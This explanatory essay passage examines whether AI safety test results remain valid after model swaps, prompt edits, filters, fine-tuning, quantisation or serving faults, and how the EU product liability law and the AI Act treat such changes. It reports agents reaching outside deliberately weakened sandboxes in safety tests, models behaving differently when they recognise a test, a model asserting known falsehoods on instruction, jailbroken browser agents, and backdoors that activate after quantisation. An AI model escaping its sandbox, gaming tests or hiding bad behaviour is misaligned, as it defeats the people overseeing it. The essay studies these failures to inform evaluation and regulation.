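An unchanged persona gives users little reason to drop habits they formed with the old model. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested how such habits affect performance after a model is updated. Participants judged whether items in a simulated factory were faulty. For each item, they could accept a model's recommendation or work out the answer themselves. They lost more by accepting a wrong recommendation than they gained by accepting a right one, so they benefited from learning where the model made mistakes.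 When the researchers replaced the model with a more accurate one that made errors where participants didn't expect them, the teams' performance could fall.

Some invented numbers show how. Suppose the old model is right on 80 items out of 100, and its 20 errors all concern items of one recognisable type. The user earns one point for accepting a right answer, loses four for accepting a wrong one, and gets nothing for working an item out by hand. Having learned the pattern, the user checks those 20 by hand and scores 80. The new model is right on 90 items. It gets 16 of the difficult 20 right but makes six errors among the 80 that the user has stopped checking. A user who keeps the old habits now scores

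74 − (4 × 6) = 50

although the model has become more accurate.

Bansal and colleagues measured this with a *compatibility score*, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. Here it is 74 out of 80, or 92.5%. They also retrained models on data about reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, and found that ordinary retraining did not reliably preserve correct answers. To address this, they penalised new errors more heavily during training, which usually made the new model somewhat less accurate. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar problem with language models. Training for compatibility avoided up to 40% of the cases in which a right answer turned wrong after an update from Meta's Llama 1 to Llama 2.

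The experiment shows why a higher average score for a new model is weak evidence that people will be safer with it. It does not estimate the danger from a toy, because the factory task gave people clear scores and many chances to learn. A parent who has listened to Kumma for a few evenings has had much less practice, and a four-year-old may not know that the bear can be wrong.

Users sometimes notice a change and are upset by it. In February 2023 Replika, an AI companion app, stopped its chatbots from engaging in erotic role-play. The companions kept their names and appearance. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) studied the reaction in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, using users' posts and experiments. Many users felt that their companion had become someone else. The stronger this feeling, the more they tended to mourn the old companion and the less they valued the new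 one. In a further study, users reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend.

A change in Replika's behaviour distressed its users, but their distress does not show whether the app had become more or less safe. Someone may grieve over a sensible restriction and never notice that a filter has stopped working. Most people also don't look for such changes. The Decoder notes that most ChatGPT users never explore the different types of model. Users' impressions of whether a companion has changed therefore cannot replace a test.

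### The name on the box

There is a good case for ignoring the layers when assigning liability and starting with the brand name. As with Ada, the name may be all that a family knows. The company named on the box chose the supplier and the settings, and it can require the supplier by contract to share the cost.

The EU's Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) follows this logic. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products first supplied after that date. It treats software as a product. A company counts as a manufacturer if it makes a product or presents itself as the maker by putting its name or trademark on it. The AI Act has a similar rule for a firm that puts its name on a high-risk system. A toymaker therefore cannot escape liability by pointing out that another company trained the model, though that company may also be liable as the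 maker of a defective component.

Under the older rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it first supplied the product. The new directive removes this defence where the defect comes from software or updates within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A maker can therefore still be liable if its bear is harmless in November and a model swap makes it dangerous in February.

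The directive also defines when a change counts as substantial. Where product safety law sets no threshold, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk. Some model swaps could meet this test, but many would not. A careful toymaker might foresee a change of supplier in its first assessment, and a swap that made the bear safer would fail the second condition. A substantial change can restart the ten-year period within which an injured person must normally bring a claim.

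The name on the box may be of little use to an injured person seeking compensation. Stan (2026), in *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds*, describes a plush toy for three-year-olds whose maker nobody could trace. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the directive lets an injured person claim against the importer. If there is no such company to pursue in the EU, a shop that fails to name its supplier within a month can become liable, as can an online marketplace in some circumstances.

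Liability law offers less protection to a child who has only heard something unsuitable. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It does not cover a frightening or explicit conversation that causes no such injury. Where there is an injury, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the company does not. A toymaker that has no record of which model its bears were using, and when, may then struggle to defend itself.

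## Do test results carry over when one layer changes?

A toymaker with good records knows which layer of its bear changed, and when, but it still has to decide which old test results to keep. That decision is difficult because measurements of new models, prompts, filters and serving software give little evidence that small changes to a system reliably cause small changes in behaviour.

### A new model under a similar name

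Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. The two models' scores on one safety test differ by a factor of more than twelve, although the version numbers suggest a modest revision.

Siren tests agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands and editing files. Companies often confine an agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic deliberately weakened sandboxes, gave the model a routine task in each, and left something outside the sandbox that would help it finish. The test used 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). The instructions might stress urgency, but they never told or permitted the model to leave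 the sandbox.

Mythos 5, the June model, used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while Mythos 5.2, the November model, did so in 3.1% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Applying the earlier result to the newer model would have greatly overestimated the risk. Opus 5.5, from a differently named line of Claude models, scored 3.3%. On this measure, Mythos 5.2 resembles Opus 5.5 far more than it resembles Mythos 5, so a model's name is a poor guide to which old results apply.

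The size of the improvement depends on what the testers count. Siren has separate measures for reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without a reasonable justification. Unjustified use fell from 25.8% of scenarios for Mythos 5 to 12.7% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 0.6–1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models, but these models still reached outside in 21–32% of scenarios. The evidence would therefore support certifying that Mythos 5.2 seldom misuses what it finds outside its sandbox, but not that it stays inside.

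Mythos 5 may also be an unusually bad starting point. In an investigation of real incidents, Anthropic found that the model seemed to be an outlier on tests of recklessness and willingness to probe boundaries. The company has not fully explained the later improvement, though it thinks training on respect for boundaries may have helped. Without a known cause, there is little reason to assume that the next version will keep the improvement.

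A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states and found that awareness of being tested shaped a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's behavioural audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for giving little indication of how much this changed the results, or in which direction.

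A rough calculation shows how much test awareness would have to explain. Suppose Mythos 5.2 had kept its predecessor's habits, except that it behaved perfectly in a share *a* of scenarios because it took them for tests. Its rate of outside use would be

39(1 − *a*) per cent

and would fall to 3.1% only if *a* were about 92%. The audit's 43% is well short of that. But the audit used different scenarios, so awareness could still account for part of the drop, or even most of it.

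Improvement on one test does not guarantee improvement on others. Unjustified use in Siren halved between Mythos 5 and 5.1, but Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often complied with system prompts to assert things it knew to be false. The improved sandbox results therefore would not have justified keeping the old honesty results.

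Even a result published under the right name may come from an earlier copy. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, published a summary of its tests of "Claude Mythos 5.2" on the day of the release. Its observations date from 23 September, nearly seven weeks earlier, and METR calls the copy it tested "Model 3 Early" in another report. Disclosing both names helps readers trace the result, but they would still need Anthropic to confirm how the early copy differed from the released one.

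Researchers documented such shifts well before agents were common. In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. When a well-known jailbreak was added, its rate fell from 78% to 31% over the same period. Without the jailbreak, GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2% to 8%. An assessor relying on the March results for questions without the jailbreak would have overestimated how often GPT-4 answered them in June and underestimated how often GPT-3.5 did.

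One changed score in the same study reflects a change in GPT-4's behaviour, but not necessarily in the ability that the test was meant to measure. The model's accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June versions, and many readers concluded that it had become less capable. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that an early version of the study had tested only primes. The March model had almost always answered "prime" and the June model almost always "not prime", so neither was doing much mathematics.

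### The same model in a changed system

Siren also shows how much other layers can change a model's behavior while the weights stay the same. The main tests ran each model without the safeguards in Anthropic's products. The researchers then added a system prompt that described the sandbox and its limits and included an instruction to stop and report if the model lacked access. This cut attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68–96%, depending on the model. They also tested a tool the model could use to report holes in the sandbox, and *auto mode*, a separate check on each action before it runs.

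With all these measures in place, Mythos 5's rate of unjustified use fell from 25.8% to 0.1%. The older model in a well-designed system therefore did better on this test than Mythos 5.2 alone. A buyer who compared only the models' scores would have ranked these two options in the wrong order.

The 0.1% figure probably overstates how well the safeguards work, because Anthropic used Siren both to tune auto mode and to test it. Anthropic also cautions that rates in tempting scenarios do not show how likely misconduct is in ordinary work. Still, the tests give a clear reason to re-test an agent after someone shortens its system prompt, even though that edit can seem trivial compared with switching to a new model.

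Filters can determine which model a user reaches. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are two names for the same underlying model. Fable, the version for the general public, has stricter safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. When its filters block a request, an Opus model answers instead. A tester who sends Fable a set of hacking prompts is therefore partly testing Opus.

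Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that requests were diverted to a substitute model, Opus 4.8, in under 5% of sessions. By November, blocked biology requests went to Opus 5. Fable 5.2 also blocked about 55% fewer requests in early use than Fable 5.1, so the strongest model now presumably answers many questions that the old filters would have diverted. Anthropic considers the new safeguards equally robust, but results from Fable 5.1 cannot establish this because both the filter and the model have changed.

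Even the developer can confuse two similar names for one set of weights. Two days after release, Anthropic revised its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Among other corrections, it changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three parts of the document.

### Grok's changed instructions

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began posting antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler because a few sentences in its instructions had changed. xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot and said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. For about 16 hours, the update had restored old instructions to be blunt without worrying about offending the politically correct, and to match the tone and context of the post Grok was answering.

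xAI found the cause by removing instructions and observing what changed, a method known as ablation. The instruction to match the tone of a post looks harmless by itself. On a site with plenty of extremist posts, it led Grok to echo them. A test of the model with its usual prompt would not have detected the problem, and neither would a reading of the instructions by someone who pictured polite users.

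xAI is right that the model had not changed, but this does not clear the model. Another model might have refused to follow the same instructions into hate speech. The fault came from the combination, and an ablation run on one model says little about the next model to receive that prompt.

A similar incident had occurred in May 2025, when somebody at xAI changed Grok's prompt without authorisation. Grok then raised claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts and promising stricter review of changes to them. Publication helps outsiders, but the July incident began in the code that assembles Grok's input, so they also need some assurance that nothing else is added to the published prompt before it reaches Grok.

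### Tools, further training and compression

A chatbot that refuses a request may carry it out once it has tools. In *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024) compared chat models with web-browsing agents built on them, and gave the agents 100 harmful tasks. Models that refused harmful instructions in chat often attempted them as agents. When people reworded the requests, an agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of the 100 tasks and one built on OpenAI's o1-preview attempted 63. These models are old, and the agents did not necessarily complete the tasks they attempted. But if Ada's maker gives its tutor web search, these results are a good reason to repeat the refusal tests with search switched on.

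Many companies also *fine-tune* a model, which means training it a little further on their own examples. This changes the weights, so the result is strictly a new model, though its seller may keep the old name. Qi, Zeng and colleagues undid much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20 (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, 2023).

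The more worrying result for an honest company is that fine-tuning on harmless data also made models less safe. The researchers used Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. After fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and that of a small Llama 2 model rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. GPT-4 graded the answers, so the exact figures depend on its judgement. Developers have since improved their defences, so a current model would probably produce different numbers. Still, the study refutes the assumption that only bad training data can invalidate a safety result.

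*Quantisation* makes a model cheaper to run by storing its weights as less precise numbers. In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) tested compressed models for toxicity, bias, privacy and other qualities. Models with 4-bit weights largely matched the originals, but 3-bit models did much worse on some of the measures. This is one of the more encouraging results for reusing evidence, because it suggests that a mildly compressed model may need only a short check.

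Applying a model's test results to its quantised version assumes that the model came from someone honest. Egashira and colleagues showed in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) that an attacker can train a model to behave well at full precision and badly after quantisation. Such a model would pass a laboratory's tests, and the customer would trigger the bad behaviour by quantising it. Anyone who relies on the laboratory's report should know the precision at which the tests ran.

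### Faults in the serving software

In August 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic described them that September in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

The longest-running fault sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for longer inputs. It began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of that model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic balanced its traffic greatly increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of active users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server during the period.

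A wrong setting on other servers sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one), and the serving software chooses among the most likely ones. The remaining fault, a compiler bug, sometimes made the software drop the most likely token.

Anthropic's account is about quality rather than safety. But a fault that discards the most probable token could in principle also turn a refusal into something else, because a refusal is made up of tokens to which the model assigns high probability. Tests of the weights on servers without the fault would not detect this.

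Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The faults also affected different platforms at different rates, so users' complaints contradicted one another. Suppose an outsider had sent 100 independent requests while 0.8% were going astray. The chance of seeing no affected request at all would have been

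0.992^100 ≈ 0.45

or nearly one in two. Real requests were not independent, because a user whose message went to the wrong server was likely to have later ones go there too. One tester might therefore have seen the fault repeatedly while another saw nothing.

### What a backend label reveals

Providers can, at least in principle, see changes that outsiders mostly have to detect from the answers. For some models, OpenAI returns a short code called a *system fingerprint* with each answer. According to its documentation, the code identifies the backend configuration that served the request, and developers should treat a new code as a sign that something has changed.

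Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the code could bind a safety claim to a configuration. They analysed 69,600 responses from 11 March to 10 May 2026, 11,600 for each of six OpenAI model names. For each measurement, they sent 100 identical requests from one American account, with the temperature, a sampling setting, at zero to minimise chance variation. They deliberately varied only the time of measurement, so they attribute the variation in codes to OpenAI's side.

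| Model name, steadiest first | Share of the commonest fingerprint | Distinct fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

The names with dates are snapshots, and even the most stable one returned 37 different codes. Its most common code appeared in 18.8% of its responses in the survey, so two of those responses drawn at random would have the same code at most 18.8% of the time. A researcher who returned to check an earlier result would therefore usually see a different code.

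A new code shows that the backend's label has changed, but not that the model behaves differently. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the code covers, and the code could change because a request reached a different group of servers. The survey recorded codes and did not compare the safety of the answers, so it gives no evidence that OpenAI secretly replaced the models behind its snapshots.

The fingerprint codes may help to tell one snapshot from another, but they change too often to show whether a single snapshot has stayed the same. The undated name gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 codes with the August 2024 snapshot, which fits OpenAI's statement that the undated name pointed to that snapshot. The other two GPT-4o snapshots shared no codes with any other name. OpenAI has since marked the fingerprint field as deprecated, and its newer programming interface omits it.

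Regulators face the same difficulty with less technical evidence. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. Ristea and Mavroudis note that it is still unclear which version of the model produced the images and which version xAI deployed to fix the problem.

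This uncertainty does not excuse the company. The images are evidence of what the service did, whatever its configuration, and a regulator can test the present service for the same fault. But without a record of the configurations, the regulator cannot tell whether xAI retrained the model, tightened a filter or restricted who could use it, and each of those repairs could fail in a different way after the next update.

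### Comparing answers to detect a substitution

An outsider can compare the answers instead of relying on labels. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) developed a statistical way to do this in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester has a trusted copy of a model and wants to know whether a commercial service is running the same one. She sends identical prompts to both and collects several answers to each prompt, because a model's answers can vary.

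She then computes a distance between the two collections. To see how large a distance chance alone would produce, she pools the answers, splits them at random many times, and recomputes the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than nearly all of the random ones, she concludes that the two sources differ.

With about ten answers per prompt, the best version of the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of alterations, so it still missed many altered models. The researchers applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights.

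A statistical difference may not be dangerous, and it may come from a setting rather than the weights. The method also needs a reference for comparison. Anyone can download Llama, but outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model such as Claude. The best they can do is compare the service's current answers with answers collected earlier. This can reveal a change since then, but not whether the service was running the right model to begin with.

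Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) considered dishonest providers in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* A provider might substitute a compressed version of a model, or send only some requests to a cheaper one. They concluded that tests based on answers alone are unreliable against subtle substitutions. The arithmetic of partial substitution helps to explain why. If a provider diverts a share *λ* of requests, the distance in a test like Gao's shrinks in proportion to *λ*, and the number of answers needed to detect it grows roughly as

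1/*λ*²

Diverting one request in ten would therefore take about a hundred times as many answers to detect as diverting all of them.

Most of this work tries to determine whether a service is running model A or model B. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that an auditor often needs to know whether the service still has the configuration tested last month. Methods that average out small variations to tell two models apart may also average out the change the auditor is looking for.

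### Attestation and behavioural fingerprints

Two techniques could give auditors a better answer. *Attestation* uses hardware to prove which configuration produced a response. It depends on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor designed so that even the server's owner cannot secretly change what runs there. For a service like Ada, it could work as follows.

1. The assessor tests a configuration and records a hash of its weights, software and settings.
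2. The provider loads this configuration into the protected area.
3. The hardware computes its own hash of what it has loaded and signs a report containing it. The report also names a key that only the protected area can use.
4. The service signs every answer with that key.
5. A school's software checks the signature on the answer, follows it to the hardware's report, and compares the hash there with the assessor's.

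If the provider changes the attested configuration, the hashes no longer match. The school never needs to see the weights, so the provider can keep them secret. Ristea and Mavroudis also describe a mathematical alternative, zero-knowledge proofs, which could let a provider prove that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model. Researchers are still developing these for AI.

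Attestation establishes identity, so a dangerous model can still have valid signatures. It also covers only what is inside the protected area. If Ada searches the web, the hash can cover the search software but not the pages it finds. The school must also reject unsigned answers. Otherwise, the provider could attest the answers that inspectors see and serve pupils from an unattested system. A provider that controls the whole attestation infrastructure could defeat the scheme, so the evidence needs a root of trust outside the company.

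The hash also cannot distinguish an important change from a trivial one, because a security patch and a new model both break the match. A school that insisted on a perfect match would lose its tutor after every patch, and allowing exceptions would require someone to judge them. The technique is also expensive. It requires the provider's cooperation, suitable hardware, and a system for managing keys at a scale that Ristea and Mavroudis say does not yet exist for AI.

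With *behavioural fingerprinting*, an outsider can check whether a model has changed without the provider's cooperation. She sends a fixed set of prompts when the assessor tests the system and stores a compact description of the answers, then later sends the same prompts and compares the results. She must first measure how much the answers vary when nothing important has changed, since otherwise every change of server would look like a new model. More prompts increase her confidence but never make her certain. The tool LLMmap distinguishes 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy using eight queries, though distinguishing known versions is easier than detecting a small change within one.

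A provider that knows the probes can tune a new configuration to answer them as the old one did. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing some probes so that others can repeat the check, while keeping the rest private and changing them regularly. If the private probes show a change and the public ones don't, the provider may have adapted to the published set. The private probes must look like ordinary traffic and come from varied accounts and places, or the provider could recognise those too.

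A matching fingerprint is still weak evidence about safety. Probes chosen to tell models apart may not measure how a tutor answers a distressed child, so that behaviour could worsen while every probe result stays the same. Ada's maker cannot force its supplier to offer attestation, but it could run a few dozen of its own safety tests every night, and these would be the most useful probes. A change in the results would show that something relevant had happened, even if the firm could not tell which layer caused it.

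### Models that keep learning

All of these methods compare a system with an earlier fixed version. With *continual learning*, a model keeps changing its weights while people use it. The memory features in current chatbots leave the model unchanged and supply it with stored notes or documents. Someone can delete a harmful note, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern once training has spread it through the weights.

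Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates the problem with an imaginary programming assistant called CodeBot, which passes its safety tests and then learns from users' reactions. Some users object to its refusals, saying they are security professionals, and many of them are. CodeBot gradually learns that objections usually come from legitimate users, and it refuses less often. The original refusal test results no longer describe its behavior, even though nobody has attacked it or released a new version.

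If a model keeps learning from its conversations, engineers could test a copy of its weights from a given day, but by the time they finished, users would be talking to a later model. If they tested the live model instead, it might learn from the tests and get better at passing them without becoming safer. Version names would also lose their meaning, because there is no natural point at which the model becomes a new one.

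Oxford AIGI suggests logging what a model learns, keeping the parts that encode safety separate from the parts that adapt, and setting *drift bounds*, which would trigger new tests when a model moves too far from its tested state. If *s*₀ is the tested state and *s*ₜ the state at time *t*, a drift bound requires

d(s₀, sₜ) ≤ ε

for some measure of distance *d* and limit *ε*. The hard part is choosing *d*. The fine-tuning experiments with ten harmful examples suggest that a small amount of training can matter a great deal, so a count of updates or a distance between weights could miss a dangerous change. A distance between answers depends on which questions the testers ask. Inspecting the internal mechanisms behind refusals might give earlier warning, but researchers do not yet have mature methods for tracking such mechanisms as a model learns.

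In January 2026, Oxford AIGI considered continual learning at scale some way off for the most capable models, but parts of some systems, such as ChatGPT's router, already learn continually. A provider could keep fixed versions by collecting what a model would have learned and releasing it in tested weekly batches. Until the next batch arrived, though, a programming assistant would repeat mistakes its user had already corrected.

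## High-risk systems under the EU AI Act: replacing the model in a recruitment tool

Measurements can show how much a system has changed since it was tested, but a law must also set how much change invalidates the assessment. The EU's AI Act does this for *high-risk* AI systems, whose failures could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act requires an assessment of the whole system for a stated purpose, not of the brand or the model alone, although developers of general-purpose models have separate duties.

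A system can be high-risk for two reasons. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that EU safety law already requires an outside body to assess, such as AI in robot-assisted surgery. Or its purpose may appear in the Act's Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use in employment. Ada would fall under education if schools used it to score exams.

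Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The provider of a hiring tool does this assessment itself. Among the uses listed in Annex III, outside assessors currently deal only with biometric systems, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. So the company that replaces a model usually also decides whether the replacement matters, though a national authority can later disagree.

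### The test for a substantial modification

Article 3(23) of the Act defines a *substantial modification*. The change must come after the system has reached the market, and the provider must not have foreseen or planned it in the first conformity assessment. It must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it. In short:

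substantial = unforeseen and (compliance affected or purpose changed)

Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. Recital 128, part of the explanatory text before the articles, treats the modified system as new and gives a change of operating system or software architecture as a possible example. The recital covers changes that "may affect" compliance, which is slightly wider than the definition of substantial modification, and a cautious provider would follow the wider wording.

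Under Article 43(4), changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning after release do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them at the start and described them in the technical documentation. This exception fits a tool that adjusts its rankings as recruiters accept or reject its suggestions. It fits a model swap less well, because the vendor installs a finished replacement. But a vendor that planned the swap can rely on the Act's definition of a substantial modification, which excludes foreseen changes to any high-risk system.

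### Who becomes the provider

Article 25(1) can make another company the provider, with all the duties that follow, if it

- (a) puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- (b) substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk; or
- (c) changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* notes that these rules can reach importers, distributors and deployers (the organisations that use a system).

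Under point (a), the brand affects who is responsible, but not whether the evidence is still valid. A recruitment agency that sells a vendor's tool under its own name can become the provider without changing the tool. A vendor that replaces the model but keeps the name remains the provider, and may need a new assessment.

Point (c) can also apply without a technical change. Suppose a company pays for access to a general-purpose chat system and writes software that sends it a job description, a batch of CVs and a request for a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of the resulting tool because it has given the unchanged chat system a high-risk purpose.

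A new provider needs information that may be available only from the original provider. Article 25(2) requires the original provider to supply documents and reasonable technical access, unless it has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. Article 25(4) requires companies that supply components for a high-risk system to agree in writing what help they will give, and it contains no similar opt-out. It is unclear whether a supplier that forbids high-risk uses still owes that help when a customer builds the supplier's system into a hiring tool.

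### A new model in an assessed hiring tool

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a retailer that buys a high-risk system for screening job applications. The vendor has assessed the system for ranking candidates against a defined profile for entry-level retail jobs. In one version, the vendor later replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer one, and this significantly affects the system's accuracy.

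The paper comes from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank. CERRE members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that gave the series support or input, and CERRE discussed the drafts privately with corporate members, regulators, EU institutions and civil society groups. The paper states that the views are the author's alone. The companies' involvement is relevant to Schnurr's argument for leniency towards routine updates, because companies that update their software often would benefit from a narrow definition of substantial modification.

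Schnurr does not conclude either way about replacing the model, because the answer depends on what was anticipated in the first assessment. Going through the definition in order shows what a vendor would need to find out.

**Did the vendor foresee the change?** A vendor that writes in the file that the tool "will use the best available model" has foreseen a swap only loosely, because there is nothing specific to assess. Schnurr notes that even planned learning must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. The same standard makes sense for a planned swap. A useful plan would describe the kind of replacement, the tests it must pass and the results it must achieve.

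Suppose the vendor's plan allows newer versions of the same supplier's model and requires a test on 2,000 old applications that experienced recruiters have judged. Of these, 1,000 came from suitable candidates, 800 of them under 50 and 200 aged 50 or over. The tool makes a *wrongful rejection* when it leaves a suitable candidate off the shortlist. The Act sets no pass marks for hiring tools, so the vendor has chosen its own limits. All the figures are invented.

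| Measure | Declared limit | Old model | New model A | New model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | At least 85% | 86% | 89% | 91% |
| Wrongful rejections, under 50 | At most 12% | 10% | 8% | 5% |
| Wrongful rejections, 50 and over | At most 12% | 11% | 10% | 18% |
| Gap between the groups | At most 3 points | 1 point | 2 points | 13 points |

Model A is within every limit, so the vendor can argue that it planned this change and needs no new conformity assessment. Model B is more accurate than either of the others, with 180 mistakes in 2,000 applications against the old model's 280. But it rejects 36 of the 200 suitable older candidates, compared with 22 for the old model. The plan allowed only replacements that stayed within the limits, so it does not cover model B.

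Model A's result is less certain than it looks because the test included few older candidates. With a sample of 200, the margin of error around a rate of 10% is about four percentage points, so the true rate could exceed the 12% limit. Model B's rate of 18% has a margin of about five points, so it is probably over the limit. A good plan would therefore specify how many people from each group the test must include, as well as the limits.

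Switching to Model B very probably affects compliance, because it raises the risk of unfair treatment for one group. In a new conformity assessment, the vendor would have to explain why a tool that rejects nearly one in five suitable older applicants still meets the Act's requirements. It might do better to keep the old model or adjust the new one.

Model A is harder to classify if the vendor had no plan. The tool improved on every measured rate, though the gap between the groups widened by a point. Under a literal reading of the Act, a change can "affect" compliance without making it worse. The Commission's *Blue Guide*, a 2022 notice on EU product rules, suggests a narrower reading. It treats a changed product as new only if, among other conditions, the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased. Schnurr notes that the Act's concept draws on this older one. On the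 narrower reading, model A might not need a new assessment, but the vendor would know this only after repeating the tests.

Rejection rates also measure only part of compliance. Schnurr suggests that official guidance should count significant changes in robustness and interpretability as well as in bias and accuracy. A new model might rank candidates well but give recruiters vaguer reasons for its rankings, which would make the required human oversight less effective. It might also be easier to manipulate with a CV containing hidden instructions.

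Swapping the model does not by itself change the tool's purpose, which is still to rank applicants for entry-level retail jobs. The purpose would change if the vendor or the retailer used the new model's abilities to offer something else. In Schnurr's main version of the example, the retailer's human resources department starts using the tool to evaluate existing employees for promotion. It feeds in attendance and performance reviews and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. If these changes were not foreseen in the first assessment, they are likely to be a substantial modification, and the retailer would become the provider under point (b).

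Extending the tool from entry-level jobs to every job the retailer advertises is more ambiguous. The tool would still be for recruitment, a single use in Annex III, but it was assessed for a narrower purpose. Schnurr thinks that moving from one listed use to another can generally be assumed to be substantial, and asks the Commission to clarify what happens when a purpose expands within a single use. A tool that has learned to rank shelf-stackers may rank accountants badly, so the retailer has a practical reason to test it again however the law settles the question.

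### Which tests to repeat

Under the Blue Guide, a company carrying out a full new conformity assessment of a modified product does not have to repeat tests or write new documents for aspects that the modification does not affect. The Commission's *CRA draft guidance* of March 2026, on a separate law about the security of digital products, quotes this passage in full. The company that makes the change must show which parts of the old documentation remain valid. It is also responsible for the whole modified product, even where it relies on old tests.

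This allowance saves less work after a model swap than after most changes, because nearly everything the hiring tool produces depends on the model. The vendor would have to repeat the tests of accuracy and of wrongful rejections by group. It should also check groups for which it had declared no limits, since a new model can introduce a bias the old one lacked. It would also need to repeat the tests of unusual CV layouts, hidden instructions and the reasons given to recruiters. Any filter applied to the model's answers would need retesting as well, because it may miss the new model's phrasing.

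The vendor should test human oversight again even if the screen looks the same, because recruiters may keep habits they formed with the old model, as Bansal and colleagues' experiment suggests. The test should include both recruiters who have used the old tool and newcomers. The vendor probably doesn't need to repeat its tests of passwords, access rights and the deletion of old applications, provided the swap did not change where the data go.

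An A/B test of a hiring tool on real applicants could itself breach the Act. The Act exempts research and testing done before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 separately allows such testing for high-risk systems under conditions that include a test plan, registration, official oversight and the participants' informed consent.

If a vendor quietly sent one application in ten to the new model, an authority could regard this as putting a modified system into service. If the modification were substantial, the vendor should have assessed it first. Running old applications through the new model, as in the invented test, largely avoids this problem because nobody's chance of a job depends on the outcome. The results may be less realistic if applicants have since changed how they write their CVs.

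### How broadly to draw the first assessment

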